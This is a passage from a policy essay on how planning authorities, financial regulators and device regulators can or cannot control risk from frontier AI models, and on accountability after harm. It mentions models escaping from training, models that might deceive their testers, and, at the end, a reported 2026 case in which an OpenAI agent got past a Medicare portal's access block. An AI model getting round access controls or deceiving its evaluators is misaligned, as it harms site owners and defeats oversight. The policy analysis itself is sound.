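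An agreement can be more detailed than a condition, and a tenant with a lease can sign it directly. The tenant might agree to guard against loss of control by keeping training machines off the public internet and reporting any escape. It might also agree to protect the weights from theft to help prevent misuse. These promises all concern equipment on the site, so the council can at least argue that they relate to the use of the land.

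A promise to let outsiders test every model before release is harder to justify as a section 106 obligation. The council may count such an obligation as a reason for granting permission only if it is necessary to make the development acceptable in planning terms, directly related to the development, and fairly and reasonably related to it in scale and kind. The tenant could make the testing promise in an ordinary contract instead, but the council would have to leave it out of the planning decision, as with the community fund in the wind-turbine case. The tenant also has little reason to sign a contract that the council can't demand.

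Agreements fail when the person who signs does not control the model or when nobody at the council would notice a breach, and they can also come too late.

#### The Iver data centre

Although the Iver case concerned electricity and water, the planning authority's mistake would be easy to repeat with AI. The developer Greystoke wanted to build a 90 MW data centre on a former landfill site in Buckinghamshire's green belt. The council refused two applications. Ministers took over the second and granted outline permission on 9 July 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government ‘blindly accepted’ Iver datacentre environmental assurances, it is claimed*.

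Both the council and the government's Planning Inspectorate had concluded that the project did not need an environmental impact assessment. Greystoke had assured them that air cooling would keep water use low and that the data centre would not harm the local electricity supply. The technology campaign group Foxglove and the charity Global Action Plan took the government to court.

On 19 January 2026, three days before the first hearing, the government conceded that the court should quash the permission. The government explained in a letter that ministers had ruled out an assessment because of measures described in the developer's energy and sustainability statements, but the permission did not secure all of those measures. It called this a "serious logical error". Greystoke continued to defend the permission, and the High Court allowed the claim to go ahead on all grounds, according to Leigh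 Day's *Government admits to “serious error” as permission granted for legal case* (2026), an account by the campaigners' solicitors.

In April the developer, Greystoke, accepted that a contract with the council would have to make the measures binding, according to Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026). Global Action Plan's *Landmark data centre case sets precedent for binding environmental protections* (2026) says that residents still face a data centre they do not want. The law firm Gowling WLG had expected the court to quash the permission by consent, but neither group's April announcement reports a quashing order. Both groups overstate the outcome by calling it a precedent, since one developer's concession does not bind courts in later cases.

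Suppose a planning report says that the risk from a tenant's AI models is low because the tenant tests them and guards the weights. If nothing obliges the tenant to do either, the council is relying on protection it cannot enforce. It should either make these measures binding or assess the risk without them. With AI models it will often have to do the latter, because it has no power to require the most useful measures.

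### Granting permission in stages

A council may know little about future models, but English planning law makes it difficult to approve the building now and consider the models later. Outline permission settles whether the development may go ahead and leaves "reserved matters", such as layout and appearance, for later approval. The council can't then reopen the decision on the grounds that a new model is dangerous.

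The government faced a related limit at Iver. Tucker writes in *Data centres*, a guide for developers, that after the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *CG Fry*, the government accepted that it could no longer rely on securing mitigation at the reserved matters stage.

The council could instead require the site to be built in stages. For example, a condition could allow the first 100 MW to open and hold back the rest until the electricity network had enough capacity. This would slow the growth of computing power at the site, which might leave more time to learn from incidents involving earlier models. But the requirement for starting the next stage has to concern planning. A condition that held back the second stage until Parliament created an AI regulator would depend on an event that the developer could not bring about and that might never happen.

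Staging works much better for an authority whose licences are limited in time or scope. A medical-device regulator might first approve the clinic assistant only for reading messages, then let it change appointments after a year without serious errors. This directly limits what the assistant could do if its operators lost control of it, but does little to stop people misusing the same model through other products.

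Even where staging is lawful, officials may be reluctant to refuse the second stage once a developer has spent hundreds of millions of pounds on the first.

### Referring the case to ministers

A council can ask the Secretary of State to "call in" an application, which means deciding it in the council's place. Section 77 of the 1990 Act gives the minister this power, but the minister may decline the request. The government has already taken over the final decision on a £9.5 billion data centre at Stewartby from Central Bedfordshire Council (Hutchinson, 2026, *Fears for local wildlife as £9.5bn Stewartby data centre bypasses local council control*).

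Since January 2026, the developer of a large data centre has also been able to ask to use the national infrastructure procedure, in which a minister decides the application from the start. Osborne Clarke's *Planning, AI and cyber rule changes bring new risks* (2026) says it was still unclear in June which data centres would qualify. The government was expected to settle this in a national policy statement for data centres.

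Ministers are better placed than a council to consider AI risk because they can consult the AI Security Institute and the intelligence agencies, and can ask colleagues to introduce legislation. Referring an application to them also meets Lord Sales's concern in *Finch* about local bodies making national policy. But a minister who decides a planning application applies planning law, and any conditions must pass the same tests as a council's. Referral therefore addresses misuse or loss of control only if it prompts the government to use other powers or create new ones.

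Ministers also make mistakes, as Iver showed. A council that refers a case should say exactly which risk it could not match to a regulator and which bodies it asked. Otherwise the minister may consider traffic and landscape and grant permission while the risk still has no regulator.

### Refusing permission

A refusal can stop a developer from using one site. If computing power is scarce, that might delay a dangerous model, but the developer may find another site or rent machines abroad. A refusal does not prevent misuse of existing models, which anyone can run elsewhere.

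If the council refuses permission, it must give planning reasons, and the applicant can appeal to the Secretary of State. Buckinghamshire's experience shows that a refusal may achieve little when national policy favours data centres. Refusals tied to specific planning policies are easier to defend. In Scotland, where planning policy differs from England's, a proposed "green data centre" at South Gyle in Edinburgh was refused in February 2026 despite a recommendation to approve it. Tucker reports that the scheme failed local criteria for being genuinely green.

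A refusal can also contradict the findings behind it. Solicitors Journal's *High Court quashes planning refusal in Greystoke CB v Secretary of State* describes an inspector's decision on a large warehouse scheme near Banbury. The inspector found that the scheme's effects on traffic were too small for national policy to allow refusal on highways grounds, but then dismissed the appeal mainly because of congestion. The High Court quashed his decision because he had not taken that finding into account when he weighed the scheme's benefits and harms.

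A council would have a similar problem if it found the evidence on a model too thin to support any conclusion and then gave the model more weight than any other factor. Refusal is easier to justify when the authority's own statute covers the danger. For example, if tests showed that the clinic assistant sometimes cancelled appointments without permission, the device regulator could refuse it on ordinary safety grounds.

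### Granting permission and recording the gap

The last option is to grant permission and state in the decision that no regulator controls the risk. An authority needs no extra power to do this, since it can put the finding in its reasons and send them to the responsible minister. This doesn't make misuse or loss of control less likely, but the next official won't have to assume that somebody checked, and the government can't easily claim that nobody told it.

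Recording that no regulator covers a risk does not excuse an unlawful decision. If the harm is a likely effect that the law requires the authority to assess, the authority must still assess it.

#### Moon Express

American regulators used this approach in 2016, when the company Moon Express wanted to put a small lander on the Moon. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, governments must authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licensed launches and re-entry, the Federal Communications Commission licensed radio use, and the Commerce Department licensed Earth-observation satellites. No agency oversaw other private missions once they reached space, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Moon Express Receives USG Approval for Lunar Lander* explains.

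In a letter to Congress of 4 April 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2016) wrote that existing licences did not, by themselves, give the government a clear way to meet its treaty duty for new kinds of mission. The office proposed a law under which the FAA would coordinate a review of each mission.

Moon Express could not wait, because it had raised $30 million of the $55 million it needed and wanted proof that the government would allow the mission before it raised the rest. On 8 April it asked the FAA for a payload review, which is normally part of a launch licence. It also volunteered information to other agencies, such as the State Department.

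The FAA approved the payload on 20 July. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet*, the agency found that launching the lander would not endanger public safety, property, national security, foreign policy interests or treaty obligations. Under its own statute, the FAA could enforce what the company had told it about the mission, and the FAA and the State Department agreed that doing so would satisfy the treaty for this mission. The company launching the lander would still need its own licence.

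The FAA also stated that its approval did not extend to later missions by Moon Express or anyone else. It warned that it might need additional authority to approve some of those missions, and noted that Congress had already received suggested legislation.

A planning authority can copy the FAA's record more easily than its approval. The FAA's statute already let it consider foreign policy and treaty obligations, and the agency could act if the company departed from its own description of the mission. The FAA was also reviewing one spacecraft with a fixed plan. A council has no such power over AI models, and it is approving a building where the tenant may train many of them.

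Congress had still not filled the gap ten years later. In March 2026, the Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) listed activities that existing legislation still did not cover, including satellite repair, private space stations and data centres in orbit. Successive governments and Congresses had failed to agree on a system, partly because the Commerce and Transportation departments both wanted to run it, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026).

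The Commerce Department is setting up a voluntary certificate for companies that accept a short list of requirements. The Office of Space Commerce suggests that the Federal Communications Commission could waive its own rules on space debris and make compliance with the certificate a condition of the radio licence. The commission could then enforce requirements that companies had accepted voluntarily. A licensing authority could use a certificate from an AI testing body in a similar way if the authority's statute covered the risk and the certificate set a clear standard.

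### A worked application

In this invented example, a developer asks an English council for permission to build a 300 MW data centre on farmland. The developer's tenant, which has a 15-year lease, says it will train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) there. It has published a safety plan and promises an independent audit of every model.

The council requires an environmental impact assessment, because the project would use more than three times as much power as the one at Iver. Officers then consider whether they could assess the models as well. A rough calculation shows how many there might be. Assume that each AI chip uses 1.5 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment, and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

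- 300,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW = 200,000 chips
- 200,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second
- 10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁹) = 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days

At that rate, the tenant could train about 25 models a year above the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law, but it would probably train fewer, larger models and use many of the chips to serve customers. Most of the models do not exist yet, so the council can't examine them before it decides.

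#### How much a partial regulator would catch

The officers also want to explain to councillors why it matters how much of the risk a regulator covers. They use made-up figures because nobody has measured the real ones. Their example has 100 dangerous failures and a regulator that catches 80% of those within its remit. If its remit covers half of them, the regulator catches 40 and misses 60. A further independent check that catches 30% of the remaining failures would stop 18, leaving 42.

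| Failures within the regulator's remit | Caught by the regulator | Slip through | Slip through after a further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 80 | 20 | 14 |
| 50 | 40 | 60 | 42 |
| None | 0 | 100 | 70 |

In this example, extending the regulator's remit from half the failures to all of them prevents 40 more failures, while adding the further check prevents 18. To match a full remit, the check would have to catch two-thirds of the 60 failures.

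The calculation assumes that:

- every failure matters equally, although one severe failure could do more harm than the other 99;
- "caught" means caught in time to prevent the harm;
- the regulator is equally good at catching every kind of failure within its remit;
- the further check catches 30% of failures both inside and outside the remit, whatever the regulator has missed.

The last assumption is the weakest. If the auditor uses the same tests as the regulator, it may catch only failures the regulator would have caught anyway, in which case all 60 would remain. If it works independently but reviews only matters within the regulator's remit, it would stop 3 of the 10 failures the regulator missed there and none of the 50 outside the remit, so 57 would remain.

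The British site belongs in the bottom row for the tenant's decisions to train and release models. Sector regulators might catch some failures later, when the models reach banks or clinics, but the council does not know how many, so it should not place the site in the middle row. It also can't use the 70 in the last column unless somebody secures the audit and shows that it works.

#### What the council decides

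The council asks the AI Security Institute for advice. The Institute replies that it has tested one of the tenant's earlier models but can't comment on future ones. The council then asks the Secretary of State to call in the application, and the Secretary of State declines.

The officers recommend making the safety contact a condition of permission. They also recommend a section 106 agreement that commits the developer and tenant to the energy and water measures in the environmental statement. The tenant refuses to make its audit promise binding, so the officers give it no weight. Councillors grant permission because they think the benefits outweigh the effects on the landscape and other planning harms. Their decision record might read as follows.

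| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | A 300 MW data centre; the tenant intends to train frontier models |
| Risks considered | Misuse of the models; loss of control during training or after release |
| Environmental assessment | Completed for the building, energy and water. The council could not reach a reasoned conclusion on harm from future models, and does not find that the risk is low |
| Bodies checked, 10 December 2026 | AI Security Institute: can test by agreement, no power to stop a release. Sector regulators: power over some uses. No British body controls training or release |
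| Advice received | The Institute's reply, published in full. It did not assess future models |
| Measures secured | Safety contact, by condition; energy and water measures, by section 106 agreement |
| Measures promised but not secured | Independent audit of each model. The council gave this no weight |
| Referral | The council asked the Secretary of State to call in the application on 15 December 2026. The Secretary of State declined |
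| Remaining gap | No public body must decide whether the tenant's models are safe to train or release |
| Reasons for granting | The planning benefits outweigh the planning harms. The council did not assume that another body would control the models |
| Notification | Copies sent to the planning and technology ministers and to the Institute |
| Next check | When the developer applies to extend the site, or when Parliament changes the law |

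The entry on environmental assessment distinguishes uncertain risks from low ones, as Lord Leggatt did in *Finch*. Listing secured and unsecured measures in separate rows should prevent a repeat of the mistake made at Iver.

#### If the site were in the European Union

In Ireland, the planning authority for the same data centre could name the European Commission in its record if the tenant supplied its models in the EU. The authority should ask where the tenant plans to sell, because a tenant that trained models in Ireland only for American customers might fall outside the EU's rules on models.

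If the tenant supplied the European market, the entry on bodies checked would list the Commission's powers. The gap would be smaller but would include small-scale misuse and, until the Commission settles the point, escapes during training or internal tests. The authority would still record that no public body has to approve a model before its release.

With the invented figures, that unsettled point makes a large difference. If the Commission could act on all 100 dangerous failures and caught 80% of them, it would miss 20. If half of the failures happened before release and it could not act on those, it would miss 60. An independent audit that caught 30% of those 60 would reduce the number to 42, provided that the auditor could examine models before release.

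National planning law would decide whether the Irish authority could rely on the Commission. The authority would still have to secure any measures of its own. It would have less reason to refer the case to ministers solely on the ground that nobody was responsible for the models, and it could send its questions about the tenant to the AI Office.

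## Making the licence-holder answer for a model it did not build

Banks and medical-device makers must follow their regulator's rules for as long as they trade, whereas a planning authority has little further say once it has approved a building. The rules for banks and device makers cover what they buy from other firms as well as what they build. A regulator with no power over an AI developer can therefore ask a bank or device maker why it trusts the developer's model, and can punish the firm if the answer is poor.

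In theory, a licence-holder that must answer for a developer's model will insist on stricter terms or threaten to buy elsewhere, and the developer will improve the model to keep the sale.

### From a bank's licence to its model

Suppose a British bank lets customers report stolen cards to an AI assistant, which can freeze a card. The bank wrote the assistant's instructions and connected it to the card system, but rents the model from an American developer. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, authorised the bank with the Financial Conduct Authority's consent, but neither regulator authorised the developer.

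Under the outsourcing rules, a bank that hands an important function to a supplier remains fully responsible to its regulators for that function. It must check the supplier before signing, monitor it afterwards and have a plan for leaving. For the most important arrangements, under PRA guidance, the contract should give both the bank and its regulators rights to information and audit.

Under the operational-resilience rules, the bank must also identify its important business services, set a limit on how much disruption to each service its customers could tolerate, and stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions. If freezing stolen cards is such a service and the limit is two hours, the bank needs another way to freeze cards when the model is down, such as a telephone team. Faegre Drinker (2025) lists both sets of rules among those that bear on financial firms' use of AI.

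A bank is also responsible if its model runs without outages but freezes the wrong cards. The Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good and bad AI practice in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, it proposed no new rules and expects firms to apply the existing ones. In *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin interprets this as a warning that firms cannot outsource responsibility to technology vendors or language models.

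#### The manager whose name is on it

British financial regulation also assigns responsibilities to named people. When a bank breaks a rule, its regulator can act against the senior manager responsible for that part of the business if it shows that the manager did not take the steps one could reasonably expect of someone in that job.

The regulators have already used these powers over a supplier's failure, though not one that involved AI. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform run by Sabis, a company in the Spanish group that then owned the bank. The move locked many customers out of their accounts. The British regulators fined TSB and its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, but not Sabis. They fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, and the PRA fined Abarca £81,620 the following year. The PRA found that he had not made sure TSB supervised the outsourcing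 properly, and that he had accepted Sabis's assurances of readiness too easily.

A manager who took an AI developer's word that its model was safe would be in a similar position to Abarca. But the rules require only what a manager could reasonably do, and Abarca could have asked a sister company harder questions. If no bank can examine a developer's training methods, a regulator can hardly punish one manager for failing to examine them. The duty therefore weakens where the public most needs the information. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, a submission from the industry's lobby group, asks for more clarity on how the senior-manager rules apply when unregulated technology providers are in the supply chain.

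The regulator does get information this way. The Financial Conduct Authority has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Those reports will come from financial firms, so they will describe what a model did inside those firms.

### When many banks depend on one supplier

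Each bank can plan for losing its own supplier, but the plans may fail together if they all rely on the same two alternatives. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 firms on their use of AI in 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of the firms' AI systems and 53% of the most important ones. The three largest model providers accounted for 54% of the relationships firms reported with such providers.

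Parliament responded to this kind of dependence by creating the critical third parties regime, which lets financial regulators supervise a supplier directly. Under Part XVIII of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if it thinks that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Before deciding, the Treasury must consider how far essential activities depend on those services and how many firms use them, and it must hear the supplier's side.

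#### The nine companies so far

On 13 July 2026 the regulators began overseeing the first four suppliers, which were the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the British arm of Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

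None of the nine is a stand-alone AI developer, so OpenAI and Anthropic remain outside the regime. Google develops leading models, but the Treasury designated its cloud subsidiary, not the laboratory that trains them. Oversight also covers only the services on which the financial system depends, so selling a model through a designated cloud company does not by itself bring the model under supervision.

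The omission was not an oversight. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. By April its chair, Meg Hillier, was complaining that the powers were "sitting unused", according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that the committee welcomed the July designations and added that the government might later need to designate specific AI firms. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, had already accepted in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that an AI provider could qualify if the failure or disruption of its AI services would pose risks to financial stability.

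#### What regulators can demand

The regulators' rules, which the Bank of England (2024) published for its part of the regime, tell a designated company to:

- manage the risks to its important services, including those from its own suppliers;
- control changes to those services;
- test how it would cope with severe disruption;
- rehearse its plan for handling an incident;
- assess its own compliance and report the result.

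The company must also tell the regulators and its customers about serious incidents. The regulators can demand information, commission a report from an outside expert, investigate, and direct it to do something or to stop.

Their heaviest sanction is to restrict or forbid the company's services to financial firms, but a regulator may use it only if satisfied that doing so will not threaten financial stability. The sanction is therefore hardest to use against the most important suppliers, which the Treasury designated because banks could not safely lose them.

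#### Keeping a service running

The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that designating a company as a critical third party is not the same as authorising it, and that oversight is limited to the resilience of the services the company provides to UK financial firms. A model that never went offline would be resilient in this sense even if it helped criminals write malicious software.

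The Treasury would still do some good by designating an AI developer. The rules on controlling changes would give regulators a reason to ask how the developer tests an update before banks receive it. Security rules might make the model's weights harder to steal. A designated company also has a general duty to be open with the regulators. According to A&O Shearman's *UK Regulators Finalize Rules on Critical Third Parties*, this duty covers all the services the company provides, unlike the other basic rules. Regulators could argue that a developer should tell them if its model escaped from a test.

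Financial regulators would find it much harder to stop the developer from training the next model, because they must use their powers for financial purposes. They might order a developer to delay an update that could disrupt payments, but an order to withhold a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon would look like regulation of a different subject. A Financial Conduct Authority official has suggested that Britain consider regulating models directly, but for different reasons: consumers take financial advice from chatbots outside the Authority's remit, and firms depend on a few suppliers, according to The Next Web's *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*.

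### From a device's approval to its model

Medical-device law is stricter about what the software does. The firm that makes the clinic assistant must show that the assistant sorts patients' messages safely, and evidence that the service stayed online is not enough.

Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its maker claims for it. In 2023 the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), said that a language model with only a general purpose, whose developer makes no medical claims, is unlikely to be a medical device, but one adapted or directed towards medical purposes is likely to be. American and European law also start from the intended use. So the assistant is a device, but the chat service that runs on the same model generally is not, even if thousands of people ask it for medical advice.

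The maker can do much of the safety work without seeing inside the model. It can collect old messages whose urgency doctors have agreed on, run them through the assistant, and count the emergencies it misses. It can repeat the test on messages from older patients, messages written in poor English and messages sent at night. It can also have a nurse read every message the assistant marks as routine.

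Device makers already have a method for handling software they did not write, which the international standard IEC 62304 calls "software of unknown provenance". The maker must specify what it needs the component to do, record which version it uses, and review the supplier's published list of known faults. This method suits a general-purpose model poorly because the model's failures can depend on a phrase that nobody has tried yet, whereas a conventional component may have a list of a few dozen bugs, each with a description.

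#### When the model changes

A device maker's evidence applies to the version it tested. If the developer then replaces the model, the test results may no longer describe the product on sale.

The usual protection is a contract. ISO 13485, the quality standard that device makers follow in all three jurisdictions, calls for a written agreement, where applicable, that a supplier will notify the maker before making a change that could stop the component from meeting the maker's requirements. The maker then decides whether the change matters. In the European Union, a change that could affect a certified device's safety or performance needs new approval from the notified body, the private certification firm that assessed the device. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

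Repeating the whole process for every update would be slow, so the FDA lets makers get some changes approved in advance. In its December 2024 guidance on "predetermined change control plans", the FDA asks makers for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. British, American and Canadian regulators published joint principles for such plans in 2023, and the EU's AI Act makes a similar allowance for systems that continue to learn.

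For the clinic assistant, a plan might allow a new version of the model if it recognises at least 495 (99%) of the 500 emergencies in a fixed set of test messages and does no worse than the old version for any age group. If the new version caught only 490, the maker would have to keep the old one.

But the old version must still be available. Developers often let business customers stay on a dated version for a while, then withdraw it. In 2025, Anthropic's documentation promised at least 60 days' notice before it retired a public model. The FDA aims to decide a common type of application within 90 days of review, not counting the time the maker needs to run new clinical tests. If the replacement fails and the old version is gone, the maker may have to withdraw its product while it looks for another model.

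#### Three regulators and one missing licence

In a November 2024 paper for its advisory committee, the FDA said that a firm that builds on another company's model may have limited information about how the developer trained it and limited control over later changes. The FDA responds by looking at the whole device over its lifetime, with more monitoring after it goes on sale.

European law requires outside assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. British rules have let the makers of much medical software certify their own compliance, although the MHRA has planned to move more of it into higher-risk classes. Since 2024 the MHRA has also run AI Airlock, a scheme in which it uses real products to work through regulatory problems. In its 2025 guidance on AI note-taking tools, NHS England expects those that use generative AI to summarise consultations to qualify as medical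 devices.

These approaches differ in how much an outsider checks, but all of them approve or supervise the device, and none separately licenses the underlying model. A good assessor may ask the maker for the developer's test results and can reject the assistant if the developer refuses to supply them.

### What developers owe the firms that build on them

The EU's AI Act tries to repair part of this by giving the customer a right to information. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must give firms that intend to build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. The AI Office enforces this. An annex sets the minimum, which includes:

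- the tasks the model is meant to do and the kinds of system it suits;
- the developer's rules on acceptable use;
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the form and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the tools and instructions needed to integrate the model;
- where applicable, the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected it.

The list would help the clinic-assistant firm choose a model and connect it properly, but it is less useful for judging the risk of misuse or loss of control. The developer of a model with systemic risk must document its evaluation methods and adversarial testing for the AI Office, but the annex for customers does not require either. A customer could argue that it needs some of the results to understand the model's limits. Developers that signed the transparency chapter of the code of practice have agreed to answer requests for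 necessary further information, normally within 14 days.

Developers of models published under a free and open licence need not prepare this documentation unless the model carries systemic risk. A British bank or device maker has no equivalent right under British law, although it may get the same documents from a developer that also sells in Europe.

#### How responsibility moves

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system, and takes on the main duties for it, if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a company that took another firm's general office chatbot and sold it to hospitals for triaging emergency patients would become the provider of the triage system.

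The original provider must then co-operate, including by supplying information and any technical access that can reasonably be expected. But it can avoid handing over its documentation by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Under a separate rule on component suppliers, the provider of a high-risk system and the company supplying its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. The Act exempts many open-source components from this rule, but not general-purpose models.

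So the Act moves responsibility towards the firm nearest the patient and gives that firm some information, but it does not force a developer to accept the firm as a customer. A developer that dislikes the terms can forbid medical use, and a small device maker may then have to choose a weaker model or give up the product.

Responsibility for the model itself rarely passes from the developer to the licence-holder. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider of that model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Few banks or device makers would come close to that threshold. The Digital Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which are not yet in force, so in December 2026 nobody can point to a case in which Article 25 made a reluctant developer co-operate.

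### Whether responsibility without control is fair

The licensing authority can reasonably start with the bank, which is the developer's customer. The bank chose the model, or at least chose to use one, and profits from it. It decides whether the assistant may only freeze cards or may also move money, and it can keep a person in charge of decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. The bank can also lose its licence, whereas a developer in California has no British banking licence and may not have a British office.

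Financial firms seem to be using this control. Lewis Silkin reports that 80% of respondents in the survey had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. That fits the theory that responsibility makes firms careful, though they might simply not trust the technology yet. Legal 500 points out that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey, and describe those firms rather than the whole sector.

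The same survey shows that firms have less control over AI systems they did not build. For systems they had developed themselves, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers. Most relied instead on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. Outside suppliers provide more than half of the most important systems, so firms often have a limited understanding of the systems they depend on most.

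The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion in which members from banks, technology companies and universities described similar difficulties. They worried that firms could see little of a model's design and that suppliers could change it at short notice. They also thought that smaller firms were more comfortable relying on outside products but struggled to build the expertise to govern them. The members' views are not the regulators' policy.

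#### Can customers move a developer?

The usual reply is that if every bank needs audit rights to satisfy its regulator, a developer that wants to sell to banks will have to offer them. Lewis Silkin lists the terms that financial firms now seek: audit and oversight, information about training data and limitations, notice of updates, help during incidents, and a fair division of liability. But firms may not get these terms, and a firm that has never tested its plan for leaving a supplier is in a weak position to threaten to leave. Only a minority of the surveyed firms had tested such plans.

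Collective demands have a better record, at least in cloud computing. European outsourcing rules required financial firms to keep audit rights over their suppliers, which gave each bank a reason to insist on them. But a cloud company could not let hundreds of banks inspect its data centres separately. Some firms formed the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group and pooled their audits, including one of Google Cloud in 2020, so that the supplier dealt with one audit instead of many.

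A first step of this kind exists for AI. Breeden's letter mentions a Shared Responsibility Model from an industry taskforce, which sets an agreed baseline for dividing security work between AI providers and financial firms. It could save a small bank from negotiating every point alone, but it covers only security between a supplier and its customer.

Neither example shows a bank or device maker persuading a developer to train a model differently or delay a release. An auditor can check who has the keys to a server room, but methods for checking whether a model might deceive its testers are much less mature. Even full audit rights might therefore give a developer's customers little assurance about loss of control.

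#### Harm that reaches no licence-holder

Contracts also reflect what buyers want. A bank will pay for a model that keeps account details private and resists attempts by the bank's customers to trick it, but it has less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger design a pathogen.

Cyberattacks are partly an exception, because banks are among the likely victims. In the survey, 80% of respondents expected the cyber capabilities of advanced AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. But a single bank that demanded stronger safeguards would bear the burden alone, while every other potential victim shared the benefit. If all the banks left a careless developer, its revenue would fall, but attackers could keep using its model.

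| Event | Licence-holder that answers for it | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The card assistant freezes the wrong cards after an update | The bank | It may lose a customer |
| The model is unavailable for two days | The bank, if customers lose an important service for too long | Financial regulators could act directly only if the Treasury had designated the developer |
| A patient's wording tricks the clinic assistant into moving them up the queue | The device maker, if it should have foreseen this | The maker may ask for a fix or change models |
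| A thief uses the same model through another service to attack a hospital | The hospital, for its own defences only | None through the bank or the device maker |
| A model escapes from the developer's laboratory before release | None | None until customers learn of it, and then only through their contracts |

A financial or device regulator can use its licence to control the first three events reasonably well. But the thief is not a customer of the bank or the device maker, and the model may escape from the laboratory before either firm has signed a contract for it.

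## Who is accountable after harm

Suppose a thief uses a model trained at an English data centre to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because surgeons have to postpone her operation. When her family ask who is responsible, they may be asking any of four questions:

- Who caused the harm?
- Who had a duty to prevent it?
- Who must explain what happened?
- Who must pay?

Suppose a thief uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers and someone dies as a result. Who caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it, who must explain it and who should pay are separate questions, and the answers can all be different. The thief caused the harm with the model's help. The hospital had a duty to protect its computers, and the developer may have had a duty to stop its model from helping thieves. A minister may have to explain the death to Parliament although she had no part in it.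 The thief ought to pay, but the police may never find him, so the family will look for somebody else who can. A firm or public body can be accountable in one of these ways and have a complete defence in another.

### What it takes to be accountable

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, defines accountability narrowly enough for a researcher to check, whereas people often use the word for good government in general. On Bovens's definition, someone is accountable if they are obliged to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, that can ask questions and pass judgement, and if they may face consequences. The consequences may be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them.

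A developer that publishes a safety report on its website is being open, but it is accountable only if a particular body can question it about the report and the developer may face consequences depending on its answers.

Bovens lists five kinds of forum: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. Each applies its own standards, so a council may convince a court that its decision was lawful and still fail to satisfy voters.

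A forum may also struggle to find the right person to question. Thompson (1980), a political theorist, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson thought the usual answers, blaming whoever is in charge or blaming everyone together, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely, and then to examine their excuses. A planning officer might have a good excuse, such as that the tenant would have trained the model somewhere else anyway, or that she could not have known what it would be able to do.

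Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign responsibility when many people contributed to a harm. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, hold the person at the top responsible, hold every member responsible, or judge each individual on their own contribution. He considers the individual approach the fairest, but outsiders often can't find out who did what. British banking rules reduce that difficulty by requiring banks to name a responsible manager in advance.

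All four methods assume that the forum is dealing with one organisation. Harm from an AI model may involve a developer, a data-centre owner, a firm that built a product, a licensing authority and a regulator. A committee that treats each of these as a single actor can tell whom to summon, but not how to divide the blame.

### Two incidents in 2026

#### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal had blocked access to some of the information the agent was looking for. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

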